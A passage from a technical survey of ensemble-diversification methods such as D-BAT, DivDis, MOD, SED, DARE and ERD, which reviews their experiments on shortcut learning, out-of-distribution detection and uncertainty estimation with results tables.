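random labels are enough to find the best head with probability at least 1 − δ. For two heads and 95% certainty, 36 labels are enough if the error rates differ by 50 percentage points, and 220 if they differ by 20. With 20 heads and the same 20-point gap, the number rises only to 335. The closeness of the best two heads matters far more than the number of heads.

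Choosing between the heads usually takes fewer labels if the inputs labelled are those on which the heads differ most, because inputs on which they agree don't show which is better. On the stacked images, one such label was enough to find the better head, while random selection needed about 32. The bound doesn't cover this strategy, because the labelled inputs are no longer a random sample. If they are unusual, the head that does best on them may not be the best overall.

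The user can sometimes choose a head without any target labels. Lee and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that influenced each of the two heads. On a training image, one map highlighted the digit and the other the vehicle. Someone who knew the task was about vehicles could have chosen the right head from these maps.

### Experiments on finding a rule that transfers

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three artificial tasks with a perfect shortcut in training and on three more realistic ones. In the coloured-digit task, each digit had its own colour in training and a random colour in the test. The other two artificial tasks stacked images of digits with images of clothes or vehicles. Among the more realistic tasks, Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. Office-Home contains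 pictures of everyday objects in several styles, and Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, which the model must check for tumours.

The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of ensembles of two models. The unlabelled inputs on which the models were trained to disagree came from the same source as the test data. For the artificial tasks, the researchers reported accuracy only for single models, not for the two combined.

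| Task | Ordinary model | Better D-BAT model | Ordinary ensemble | D-BAT ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3 | 90.2 | – | – |
| Digits with clothes | 52.9 | 94.8 | – | – |
| Digits with vehicles | 50.0 | 73.3 | – | – |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| Office-Home | 50.4 | 51.1 | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.9 | 91.9 |

On the artificial tasks, ordinary models had close to chance accuracy, while D-BAT learned a much better rule. The gain was also large on Camelyon17, but less than a percentage point on Office-Home. On Waterbirds and Camelyon17, the better D-BAT model was more accurate than the D-BAT ensemble, so choosing one member worked better than averaging. On Office-Home, the ensemble was more accurate.

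The researchers chose the better D-BAT model by its accuracy on labelled validation images. In the artificial tasks, the shortcut was random in these images, as it was in the test images. The results therefore show that one of the two members had learned a useful rule, and that labelled images similar to the test images could be used to identify which one.

D-BAT also helped when the disagreement inputs came from a different source than the test data, though usually less. On Camelyon17, using images from a third hospital still gave 88.8% accuracy. On the digits with vehicles, replacing the vehicles in the disagreement inputs with photographs of other things, such as frogs and cats, lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 58.0%.

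Lee and colleagues mostly measured accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and shortcut on which a model does worst. In several benchmarks, they removed the training examples that were exceptions to the shortcut, so that it predicted every training label. They gave DivDis two heads and 16 target labels. In the table, JTT and Group DRO are methods that give more weight to difficult or rare training examples. The language task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its shortcut is the presence of words such as "never".

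| Task | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 7.0 | 26.5 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| Faces, first pair of attributes | 57.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| Faces, second pair | 41.1 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| Language | 22.8 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

These comparisons favour DivDis, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because the other methods need some exceptions in the training data and don't use unlabelled target images. A more informative baseline on the bird task was a pair of independently trained networks. Their ensemble scored 34.8% on the worst group, and choosing between them with DivDis's selection procedure raised this only to 36.0%. The selection labels alone evidently do not explain DivDis's 82.4%, though the independent networks also lacked the unlabelled images that DivDis trained on. With 4 labelled target images, DivDis did better than two methods that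 trained on 128.

DivDis did not always outperform other methods. On a third pair of face attributes, its worst-group accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training and 83.7% for Group DRO. On the original version of the face benchmark, whose training data includes exceptions, JTT scored 81.1% and DivDis 55.0% when the researchers tuned both methods for the worst group. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, which doesn't require knowing the groups, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

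On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled data. The gain was smaller on a chest X-ray task. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a drain that doctors have already inserted, and ordinary networks can use the drain as a shortcut. Lee and colleagues measured the chance that a network ranks an image with a collapsed lung above one without. For patients without a drain, this chance rose from 0.717 under ordinary training to 0.737 with DivDis. It was almost unchanged for patients with a drain.

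Another experiment used images made of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label. With four heads, the best accuracy for any head was 99.4% on the handwritten digit, 75.1% on the house number, 66.1% on the clothing and 53.4% on the photograph. Networks that could use only the relevant picture reached 99.7%, 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7% respectively, so the heads had learned almost nothing about the photograph, the hardest of the four.

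An earlier method from Teney and colleagues makes members' input gradients perpendicular instead of comparing their answers. Sixteen independent models trained this way reached 58.4% on the photograph. But when Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the images, those models did no better than guessing on everything except the digit, while DivDis scored about as before. In tests on stacked digits, Pagliardini and colleagues also found that the gradient method did not learn the second feature well. They attribute this to the many ways two networks can have perpendicular gradients and still use the same information.

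### Experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs

An ensemble can detect an OOD input by being less confident on it than on ordinary inputs, even if none of its members makes a correct prediction. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four models on five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and used photographs from the other five classes as the inputs on which the members were trained to disagree. They then examined the ensembles' confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes.

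A plain deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout both gave some class a probability above 0.9 on many of these photographs. On most of them, the D-BAT ensemble's highest class probability was below 0.7. On the training classes, D-BAT's accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the deep ensemble and 90.4% for dropout.

The lower confidence on these photographs is a clear improvement, but the researchers reported histograms of confidence rather than a detection score, so it is unclear how well a threshold would separate familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones. The disagreement inputs, much like the test inputs, were small photographs of objects outside the training classes, so the experiment doesn't establish that D-BAT would lower confidence on very different inputs.

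Lee and colleagues did not test detection, but others have since adapted their approach to it. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) uses a mutual-information loss to train heads on an unlabelled collection that contains outliers, and treats the inputs the heads disagree on as the outliers. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) applies a similar idea to satellite and aerial images. It blurs each training image with a probability of 0.3, then trains the heads to label the sharp images correctly and to disagree on the blurred ones.

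### Experiments on estimating uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate has to do more than rank inputs, because its size should match how often the prediction is wrong. The closest D-BAT experiment used networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Pagliardini and colleagues took a picture of each digit and formed the images

t × one + (1 − t) × zero

for t from −1 to 2. At t = 0 this is the zero and at t = 1 the one. Values in between blend the two, while values outside this range exaggerate one digit and subtract the other. The disagreement inputs were the digits from 2 to 9, some of them randomly cropped.

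Ensembles of two ordinary networks gave uncertain predictions only near the boundary between the digits, and their predictions became confident again on the exaggerated images. D-BAT ensembles gave uncertain predictions on the exaggerated images too, although both kinds of ensemble were about 99% accurate on real digits. The amount of uncertainty varied widely between the 20 repeated runs. Pagliardini and colleagues attribute this variation to the fact that training did not target these images and that members can differ in many ways.

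An exaggerated image has no correct label, so this experiment can't show whether the uncertainty matched the error rate. In general, it may not. For example, two members that give opposite answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5, which is a fair estimate only if each is right about half the time.

On Camelyon17, an ordinary model was right on about 80% of the images from the new hospital. A second member that disagreed with it on every image would be right on about 20%, and the average of their predictions would be completely uncertain. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a strong penalty for agreement can force the second member into such errors when the unlabelled data resemble the training data. For Camelyon17 they set the penalty's weight to one millionth, chosen by accuracy on labelled validation images.

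## Producing inputs to disagree on when none have been collected

D-BAT and DivDis both need unlabelled inputs from another source, which are often unavailable. For example, the developer of a tumour detector may have no images from the hospitals that will use it. Several methods therefore create inputs for the models to disagree on, by sampling at random, altering the training data or training an image generator. An older method uses the training inputs unchanged.

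### Rewarding spread on the training inputs

Liu and Yao proposed negative correlation learning in 1999. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, use it as a baseline and give its penalty on a training input as

penalty = Σₘ (μₘ − μ) × (sum of μₖ − μ over all the other members k),

where μₘ is member m's prediction and μ is the ensemble's average. Deviations from an average always sum to zero, so the second factor equals −(μₘ − μ), and the penalty is the variance multiplied by −M, where M is the number of members. For the four members that predicted 2.8, 2.8, 3.2 and 3.2, it is −0.16. Lowering the penalty therefore means raising the variance.

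This reward conflicts with fitting the training data. With squared error, the members' average error equals the error of their mean prediction plus their variance. Subtracting the whole variance from the loss would leave only the error of the mean, so individual members could be arbitrarily wrong as long as their errors cancelled. A user therefore has to subtract less than the whole variance. The method also doesn't directly affect predictions outside the training set. Like repulsion on the training inputs, it can only preserve small differences that happen to grow elsewhere.

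### Random inputs from the whole input space

Jain and colleagues moved the reward to random inputs. Their method, Maximize Overall Diversity (MOD), minimises

average training loss − γ × average variance between members on random inputs.

The random inputs need no labels, and MOD draws them uniformly from the whole range of possible inputs, on the argument that this is the safest choice when nothing is known about future inputs. With four possible inputs, a uniform sampler gives each a probability of 0.25. If every future input is the same, the divergence between the future distribution and the sampler's is log 4, or 1.39. A sampler that gave one input a probability of only 0.1 would risk a divergence of log 10, or 2.30. Uniform sampling minimizes the worst-case divergence, but it may still rarely draw the inputs that are likely to occur.

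The researchers advise choosing the largest γ that doesn't worsen predictions on held-out training data. On a toy curve with gaps in the data, four networks trained with γ = 3 gave wide error bars in the gaps, while a plain ensemble was still overconfident in one region even with 120 networks. With γ = 10, the error bars were too wide everywhere.

They also tested three variants:

- MOD-R gives more weight to random inputs that lie far from the training examples in the current batch.
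- MOD-Adv moves each random input one step towards lower variance, to find places where the members agree too much. This can double the computation.
- MOD-in rewards variance on the training inputs only.

The main experiment used 38 data sets, each recording how strongly one protein binds to every DNA sequence of eight bases. There are about 32,000 such sequences, counting a sequence and its reverse complement as one. The researchers trained four small networks on 300 sequences and held out either the strongest tenth of the binders or the sequences in which more than 80% of the bases were G or C. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better). Each column of results for familiar sequences corresponds to the held-out set in the column to its left.

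| Method | Strongest binders | Familiar sequences | Sequences rich in G and C | Familiar sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.749 | −0.427 | −0.694 | −0.565 |
| Negative correlation | 0.736 | −0.431 | −0.681 | −0.570 |
| MOD-in | 0.733 | −0.432 | −0.695 | −0.571 |
| MOD | 0.715 | −0.431 | −0.701 | −0.573 |
| MOD-R | 0.723 | −0.433 | −0.696 | −0.572 |

MOD did not reduce performance on familiar sequences. It beat the plain ensemble on 26 of the 38 proteins for the strongest binders, but on only 20 of 38 for the sequences rich in G and C. The advantage on GC-rich sequences is doubtful, although a combined significance test favoured MOD (p = 0.022). Negative correlation and MOD-in use the same penalty up to a constant factor, which tuning γ should mostly compensate for, yet their scores on these sequences differ by twice as much as those of MOD and the plain ensemble.

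Short DNA sequences also suit uniform sampling unusually well. About one random sequence in 28 has seven or eight G or C bases, so the members regularly trained to disagree on the kind of sequence used in the test.

In a harder test, Jain and colleagues trained four image networks to predict age from 2,000 photographs of men and held out the oldest tenth of the people. MOD lowered the negative log-likelihood on the held-out faces from 1.310 to 1.129 and slightly improved results on familiar faces. Negative correlation, which used no random images, reached 1.173, while MOD-in, a nearly identical method, reached only 1.263. Scores varied by about 0.2 between runs. The random images may have helped, but most of the gain could have come from rewarding variance on the training photographs.

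### Noisy copies of the training inputs

Another option is to generate inputs close to the training data. In *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) add random noise to each training input and train the model to give the noisy copy a wide predictive distribution centred on the original label, so the model becomes less certain without changing its best guess.

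The extra loss is the divergence between a normal distribution of the desired width and the model's prediction. If both have the same centre and the desired standard deviation is 1, the loss is 47 when the model's standard deviation is 0.1, zero when it is 1, and 0.32 when it is 2. The method therefore sets a target for the uncertainty and mainly penalizes predictions that are too narrow. MOD has no such target, and its reward keeps growing as the members move apart.

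Noisy copies lie near the training data, so the method depends on Hafner and colleagues' hypothesis that uncertainty learned at the boundary of the data will spread outwards to all unfamiliar inputs. It did so in their experiment with a single input variable. But the loss doesn't guarantee this, since a network's uncertainty could be high just outside the data and fall again further out.

The larger test of noise contrastive priors predicted flight delays from eight variables. When the model started with ten labelled flights and chose which others to have labelled, the priors clearly improved its predictions for later flights. When a Bayesian neural network was trained on all 700,000 flights, adding the priors left its negative log-likelihood at 4.38 and slightly raised its typical error, from 24.59 to 24.71 minutes. These experiments used single networks that output their own uncertainty.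 The same loss could apply to an ensemble's spread, but the results don't show how well that would work.

### Random inputs in high dimensions

Uniform sampling and added noise both become less useful as the number of input variables grows. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the image's average brightness has a standard deviation of only 0.005, so practically every random image averages between 0.48 and 0.52. Sampling would almost never produce a dark image, let alone a recognisable photograph. Members can therefore satisfy MOD's loss by disagreeing on random images while still agreeing on every real photograph.

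Noise added to a photograph has a similar limit, because it makes the picture grainy but doesn't replace a car with a truck. For image tasks, Hafner and colleagues suggest noise that is correlated between pixels. Jain and colleagues leave better sampling for structured data to future work.

### Generated images

Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images by removing it step by step, can produce more realistic inputs. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained them on data in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. One data set contained simple shapes whose colour, orientation, size and shape always went together, and two others contained faces. Some of the generated images combined features that had never appeared together in training. With the stacked images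 of Shah and colleagues, this would be like generating a zero above a truck after training only on zeros above cars and ones above trucks.

A generator produces realistic images of new combinations only for part of its training. Early on, the diffusion model for the coloured shapes produced many new combinations, but the images didn't resemble the data. Later the images were realistic and some combinations were still new. With further training, the model mostly reproduced the combinations it had seen. The researchers measured this with a classifier trained on every combination. A user with only the original data wouldn't have that classifier and would need another way to decide when to stop training.

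They then trained ensembles of 100 networks to fit the real labels and disagree on 3,000 generated images. They tried five measures of disagreement, one adapted from DivDis. Without a disagreement term, every network relied on colour for the shapes, and on ethnicity or pale skin for the faces. The table shows the results of rewarding each network for the absolute distance between its output and the ensemble's average. "Real images" were held-out pictures with new combinations of features, and accuracy is the networks' average on data like the training set.

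| Data set | Left the shortcut: real images | Left the shortcut: generated images | Accuracy: no disagreement | Accuracy: real images | Accuracy: generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 9% | 11% | 100% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Faces, ethnicity | 38% | 23% | 92.0% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| Faces, pale skin | 14% | 8% | 85.7% | 72.4% | 65.9% |

Generated images worked about as well as real ones on the shapes, but clearly less well on the faces. In both cases most networks kept the shortcut, and average accuracy fell by 7 to 22 percentage points. The measure adapted from DivDis reduced accuracy less on the shapes, but fewer networks left the shortcut. With generated images, 6% left it on the shapes, 2% on ethnicity and none on pale skin. The researchers counted a network as having left the shortcut if another feature predicted its answers better than the shortcut did, so it may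 still have used that feature poorly.

A generator trained on the same data can recombine what it has learned, but it has no information about anything absent from that data. If a new hospital's scanner leaves a mark that no training image contains, the generator is unlikely to produce it. Its outputs might also contain small flaws, and members could learn to disagree wherever they detect them, as they can with D-BAT when the unlabelled collection is easy to tell apart from the training data.

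### Hard training images

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, avoid generating anything. Their method, Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), applies the D-BAT loss to the labelled training images and gives more weight to those that the ensemble finds difficult:

weight of an image = ensemble's loss on it / (average loss in the batch)².

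If the average loss is 0.5, an image with a loss of 2 has a weight of 8, and one with a loss of 0.1 has a weight of 0.4. The average weight in a batch is 1 divided by the average loss, so disagreement gets little weight early in training, when every image is still difficult.

SED also compares only one random pair of members per batch. With five members, this cut the time for one pass through the data from 585 seconds to 53. The researchers trained only the last two layers of each member, on top of a large pretrained network, which made it practical to use ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

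The members have to give the correct label and differ from one another on the same images, so some must be wrong when they differ. This may be reasonable for ambiguous images. For one picture labelled "cowboy hat", some members chose "comic book", which described the picture's style. But if all members confidently get an image right by using a shortcut, the loss on that image is low and SED puts almost no pressure on them to differ.

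SED improved accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image networks tend to misclassify. An ensemble of 50 members trained with SED classified 50.6% of them correctly, compared with 42.5% for an ensemble of 50 members with varied training settings. On ordinary ImageNet images, a nearly identical SED ensemble was less accurate than a single network, scoring 83.7% against 85.4%.

To detect unfamiliar images, the researchers introduced a score that adds up the highest probability any member gives to each class. Two members with probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) score 1.8, while two that both give (0.5, 0.5) score 1. The table gives the chance that an unfamiliar image scores higher than an ordinary one. The first two rows use low average confidence as the score, and the others use the new score. Each ensemble has five members.

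| Ensemble | Plants | Other objects | Mild corruption | Severe corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.958 | 0.911 | 0.619 | 0.835 |
| Varied settings | 0.969 | 0.923 | 0.642 | 0.861 |
| D-BAT | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.599 | 0.850 |
| SED | 0.977 | 0.941 | 0.681 | 0.894 |

The SED row combines results from two ensembles, because the researchers chose the best detector for each kind of change. The one chosen for new classes was 82.9% accurate on ordinary images, about 2.5 points below the plain ensemble, and the one chosen for corrupted images was 1.0% accurate. The latter's five members gave five different labels to practically every image, corrupted or not, so only finer differences in their probabilities distinguished corrupted images from ordinary ones. An appendix lists an accuracy of 85.3% beside almost the same detection scores, but doesn't specify whether one ensemble achieved both.

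The result also depends heavily on how disagreement is measured. With mutual information as the score, an SED ensemble's detection rates were between 0.50 and 0.59, close to guessing. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members. Both entropies detected new classes well on their own, so they probably rose by similar amounts and mostly cancelled when subtracted.

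### Blurred training images

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* compares several ways of altering satellite images before choosing blur. It uses spiking networks, whose units communicate in on-off pulses. Disagreement among five independently trained networks, measured by mutual information, was 0.023 on unaltered images, 0.033 on images turned by 90 degrees, 0.053 on images with a square missing, 0.252 with added noise and 0.288 with strong blur. Blur also preserves the broad layout of a scene, which heavy noise can destroy.

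The method then rewards its heads for the mutual information of their predictions on blurred images. This selects inputs on which independent networks already disagree and increases the disagreement. It does not directly address inputs on which they wrongly agree.

The measured gains were modest, and accuracy fell only slightly. With one of the two architectures, three networks with five heads each detected images from another aerial collection at a rate of 0.971, compared with 0.951 without the disagreement term and 0.948 for five separate networks. Accuracy on familiar images fell from 98.40% to 98.30%. With the other architecture, the detection rate rose from 0.913 to 0.921.

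Results at a fixed threshold were less consistent. When the threshold on mutual information was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the second architecture accepted 39.5% of unfamiliar ones on land types that partly overlapped with the training classes. It accepted 36.0% without the disagreement term, and five separate networks accepted 31.2%.

### Large weights instead of extra inputs

Disagreement inputs of any kind may fail to represent the inputs a model will meet in use, as de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*. Their method, DARE, needs none. It reverses weight decay and makes each member's weights as large as the fit to the training data allows. Each member minimises

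training loss − λ × average of log(w²) over its weights,

where λ is 1 while the training loss is at or below a threshold τ, and 0 while it is above. Training therefore enlarges the weights until the fit becomes too poor, restores the fit, and then enlarges them again. The user chooses τ, and so decides how much accuracy on familiar data to give up.

A weight can grow cheaply if the feature it multiplies is usually close to zero in the training data. For a linear model, de Mathelin and colleagues derive the variance of weight k across members as

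max(c / sₖ² − vₖ², 0),

where sₖ² is the average square of feature k in the training data, vₖ is the correct weight and c depends on the tolerated error. Suppose the correct weights are 1 and 0, the features have average squares of 1 and 0.01, and the members may add 0.02 to the average squared error. The first weight then doesn't vary at all, while the second has a variance of 2. On a typical training input, where the second feature is about 0.1, the predictions have a variance of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. If the second feature rises to 1 on a new input, the variance is 2, a hundred times as large.

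The logarithm spreads this variance over many weights. If training rewarded the squared weights directly, all the permitted variance would go to the feature that varies least, and the ensemble would miss changes in the others. The researchers extend the result to deep networks, where the variance is high if a new input strongly activates a hidden unit that the training data barely activate. Both results assume that the members' weights are centred on the correct values, uncorrelated with each other and as spread out as the threshold permits. Because the members train independently, they could all reach the same large weights, although the researchers never saw this happen. One reason may be that the logarithm pushes positive weights up and negative ones down, which preserves the differences in sign from random initialisation.

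In the two-feature model of the stacked images, where score = a × digit + b × vehicle, DARE could separate members that rely on different features. If the target is −1 for a zero with a car and 1 for a one with a truck, any weights with a + b = 1 fit perfectly. One member might reach a = 5 and b = −4, and another a = −4 and b = 5. For a zero with a truck, their scores are −9 and 9. A real network, however, would first have to compute a vehicle feature, and Shah and colleagues found no sign of one in the outputs of their networks. The size of the scores is also arbitrary, because the weights could keep growing without any loss of fit, while the correct answer is either −1 or 1. Benchmarks are therefore needed to compare DARE's uncertainty with actual errors, and a later section covers them.

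## How much members should disagree, and on which inputs

The unlabelled inputs a developer collects are rarely all new. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022) describes a hospital that gathers a week's X-rays, some showing known conditions and others a new disease. If a method makes two members disagree on every X-ray, at least one of them will be wrong on each known condition, even if both could have recognised it. Disagreement would then be high on familiar X-rays too, so doctors couldn't use it to choose which X-rays to review.

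### Artificial labels and early stopping

Țifrea and colleagues' method, called ensembles with regularized disagreement (ERD), aims for disagreement on the new inputs only. It has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled data.
2. Pick a different class for each member.
3. Label every unlabelled image with that class, whatever the image shows.
4. Train a copy of the classifier further on the real and artificial labels together.
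5. Keep the version that is most accurate on held-out familiar images.

Suppose the labelled data contain 1,000 X-rays of pneumonia and the unlabelled batch contains 100 more. A member whose artificial label is "healthy" trains on 1,100 similar images, 100 of them wrongly labelled. Networks tend to fit consistent labels first and exceptions later, so for a while this member still classifies all 1,100 as pneumonia. The labelled data contain no examples of the new disease, so the member soon learns to classify it as healthy, while a member with a different artificial label learns to classify it as something else.

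With more training, the members would also memorise the wrong labels on the pneumonia images, and their accuracy on held-out familiar images would fall. Training should stop when that accuracy begins to fall. When the familiar images were house numbers with the digits 0 to 4 and the new ones had the digits 5 to 9, accuracy began to fall after seven passes through the data.

Țifrea and colleagues proved that a two-layer network has a suitable stopping time, when it fits the real labels and the artificial labels on new inputs but not the wrong labels on familiar ones. The proof assumes that the inputs form clusters of similar size, each containing a single class and only a limited share of wrong labels. But the method worked in experiments with far fewer new images than familiar ones, so the clusters probably don't need to be so similar in size.

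To score a new image, ERD averages the distance between the predictions of each pair of members,

distance = ½ × Σ |difference in probability|,

where the sum runs over the classes. Predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are 0.8 apart, while two identical predictions of (0.5, 0.5) are 0 apart.

The hardest tests split one image collection into familiar and new classes. The table gives the chance that an image from a new class scores higher than one from a familiar class. The second column is for a method that was given the true share of new images in the unlabelled set, and the third is for a single network trained to distinguish the labelled set from the unlabelled one. ERD used three members, and the plain ensemble used five.

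| Images | Plain ensemble | Known share of new images | Labelled or unlabelled | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

ERD was the most reliable of these methods, though its lead over the plain ensemble on CIFAR-100 was small. On CIFAR-10, at thresholds that caught 95% of the new images, ERD would also have flagged 43% of the familiar ones, compared with 61% for the plain ensemble. On a benchmark of medical images with unseen diseases, ERD had an average chance of 0.91 of ranking a new image above a familiar one, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method.

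ERD had an advantage over the plain ensemble because its unlabelled set contained images from the same new classes as the test. In the main experiments, half of the images in that set came from new classes. Țifrea and colleagues report that ERD also works with other proportions, but it needs at least a few examples of whatever it has to detect. It also can't flag an unfamiliar input as soon as it arrives, because the members have to train on a batch first.

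Disagreement in ERD indicates that an input is new, not necessarily that the classifier mislabels it. If an X-ray shows a disease outside the training classes, every available label is wrong, so the members should disagree strongly. But ERD also detected CIFAR-10v2, a newer collection of photographs of the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and the original classifier may label many of these photographs correctly.

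Shah and colleagues' images, which stack a digit above a vehicle, would be a difficult case. If the classifier responds only to the digit, it treats a zero above a truck like the labelled zeros above cars. The artificial label "truck" would then resemble a labelling error, and early stopping would prevent the member from learning it. Even if the members learned to disagree on such images, neither would have learned to recognise vehicles.

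In a related method, *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains classifiers with the ordinary loss on familiar samples and a disagreement loss on samples that may have shifted. The disagreement loss encourages a classifier to avoid a given label and otherwise stay as undecided as possible, rather than assigning it an arbitrary class to predict. With ten classes, the classifier would ideally spread its probability evenly over the other nine.

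### How often the shortcut is right on the new data

D-BAT and DivDis should also produce a member that has learned the right rule. Benoit and colleagues found that the methods' success depends on how often the shortcut gives the correct label on the unlabelled data.

Their two-dimensional example shows why this matters. The inputs are points in a square. The true class depends on whether a point lies in the left or right half, while the shortcut depends on whether it lies in the top or bottom half. All the training points come from the top-left and bottom-right quarters, where the two rules agree. Every member must separate the classes with a straight line through the centre, and the first member learns the shortcut.

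Suppose first that the unlabelled points come only from the top-right and bottom-left quarters, where the shortcut is always wrong. D-BAT trains a second rule to fit the training points and disagree with the first on every unlabelled point. Only the vertical line, the true rule, does both. DivDis trains the second rule to disagree with the first on half of the unlabelled points, so its line cuts diagonally through these two quarters. Over the whole square, the diagonal rule is right 75% of the time.

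Suppose the unlabelled points cover the whole square evenly. The vertical line disagrees with the shortcut on exactly half of them, so DivDis finds the true rule. D-BAT's penalty is lowest for the exact reverse of the shortcut, which misclassifies every training point. In the proof, members are completely certain of their answers, so a single agreement makes the penalty infinite and no reduction in training loss can offset it. In practice the outcome depends on the penalty's weight, and in experiments D-BAT found the reversed rule when the weight was large enough.

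Between these cases, DivDis recovers only part of the true rule. If the shortcut is right on 25% of the unlabelled points, it differs from the true rule on the other 75%. The second member has to disagree with the shortcut on 50% of the unlabelled points, so it is right on two thirds of the points where the two rules differ. Its accuracy over the whole square is then 83%.

The proof covers a version of DivDis that trains one member at a time. In experiments, the original version also found both rules when the unlabelled points covered the whole square, but missed the true rule when they covered only the two new quarters.

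Benoit and colleagues saw the same pattern on the stacked digits and vehicles, where the task was to recognise the vehicle. D-BAT worked best when the digit always indicated the wrong vehicle on the unlabelled images, and DivDis when it indicated the right one on half of them. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from its best setting, and changing the penalty weight or adding members did not make up for the loss.

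The effect was smaller on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise hair colour and the shortcut was gender. As the shortcut's accuracy on the unlabelled photographs rose from 0% to 50%, D-BAT's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.8%, while sequential DivDis's rose from 84.8% to 86.1%. When the shortcut was always right, D-BAT scored 74.6% and sequential DivDis 73.2%, because hair colour and gender then gave the same answer on every unlabelled photograph.

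### Why the choice of network matters

Even with suitable unlabelled data, members can differ widely without any of them being right. Suppose there are two classes and four new images, whose true labels are 0, 0, 0 and 0. Seven members could give the labels

1111, 0011, 1100, 0101, 1010, 0110 and 1001.

Benoit and colleagues proved that for N new inputs, an ensemble can have 2N − 1 members that do no better than chance, even though any two of them agree on at most half of the inputs. With four images, for example, there can be seven members, each right on at most two images, and any two of them agree on at most two. A flexible network could represent any of these labellings while also fitting the training data. Which ones it learns depends on its architecture and on any pretraining (earlier training on other data).

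To measure this dependence, the researchers ran both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The table gives accuracy in per cent on Office-Home, the collection of everyday objects, and on a version of Waterbirds in which the background predicts every training label. For Waterbirds, the accuracy is for the group of images on which the model does worst. "Best" and "second best" rank the networks by how well they did with the method in that row.

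| Data set and method | Ordinary training, best network | Method, best network | Method, second-best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 75.9 | 79.2 | 61.9 |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 75.9 | 70.7 | 55.9 |
| Waterbirds, D-BAT | 30.1 | 67.7 | 57.2 |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | 30.1 | 70.5 | 49.4 |

Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 21 percentage points. On Office-Home, this drop was far larger than D-BAT's gain over ordinary training, and DivDis was less accurate than ordinary training with the same network. On Waterbirds, both methods brought large gains, but only with suitable pretraining. The best network there was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and without pretraining the same architecture reached only 15.0% with D-BAT and 25.0% with DivDis.

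A user can't easily predict which network will work. A vision transformer did best on Office-Home but scored only 22.7% with DivDis on Waterbirds. The network with the highest accuracy on ImageNet was not the best in any of the four rows.

In a further test, the researchers labelled images using the rules that D-BAT's and DivDis's members had learned on CIFAR-10, then trained pairs of new networks on those labels. The new networks agreed with each other on about 82% of held-out images, compared with 83% when trained on the true labels and 63% when part of the labelling was random. The members had therefore learned consistent rules that other networks could learn too, rather than simply guessing. But these rules were only 60.1% accurate for D-BAT and 57.3% for DivDis, when guessing would give 50%.

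Adding members didn't help either. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's best member scored 57.1% whether the ensemble had two members or five, because the third, fourth and fifth scored only about 45%. DivDis's best member stayed between 48% and 52%. DivDis did worse with 64 heads than with a few, perhaps because its loss is hard to optimise when averaged over so many pairs of heads.

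The best network can also change with the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and constructed two shortcuts, one that a fully connected network learns more readily and one that a ResNet-18 learns more readily. Both shortcuts were always right on the training images. In one unlabelled set, the fully connected network's shortcut was always wrong and the ResNet's was right half the time. In the other set, the two rates were reversed.

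| Unlabelled set | Simple network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network's shortcut always wrong | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet's shortcut always wrong | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT worked only when the shortcut its first member learned was always wrong on the unlabelled images. The user therefore has to know both which shortcut the chosen network will learn and how the new data differ from the training data. The researchers ran this experiment only with D-BAT but expect DivDis to behave similarly.

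### ACE, which requires disagreement on a chosen share of inputs

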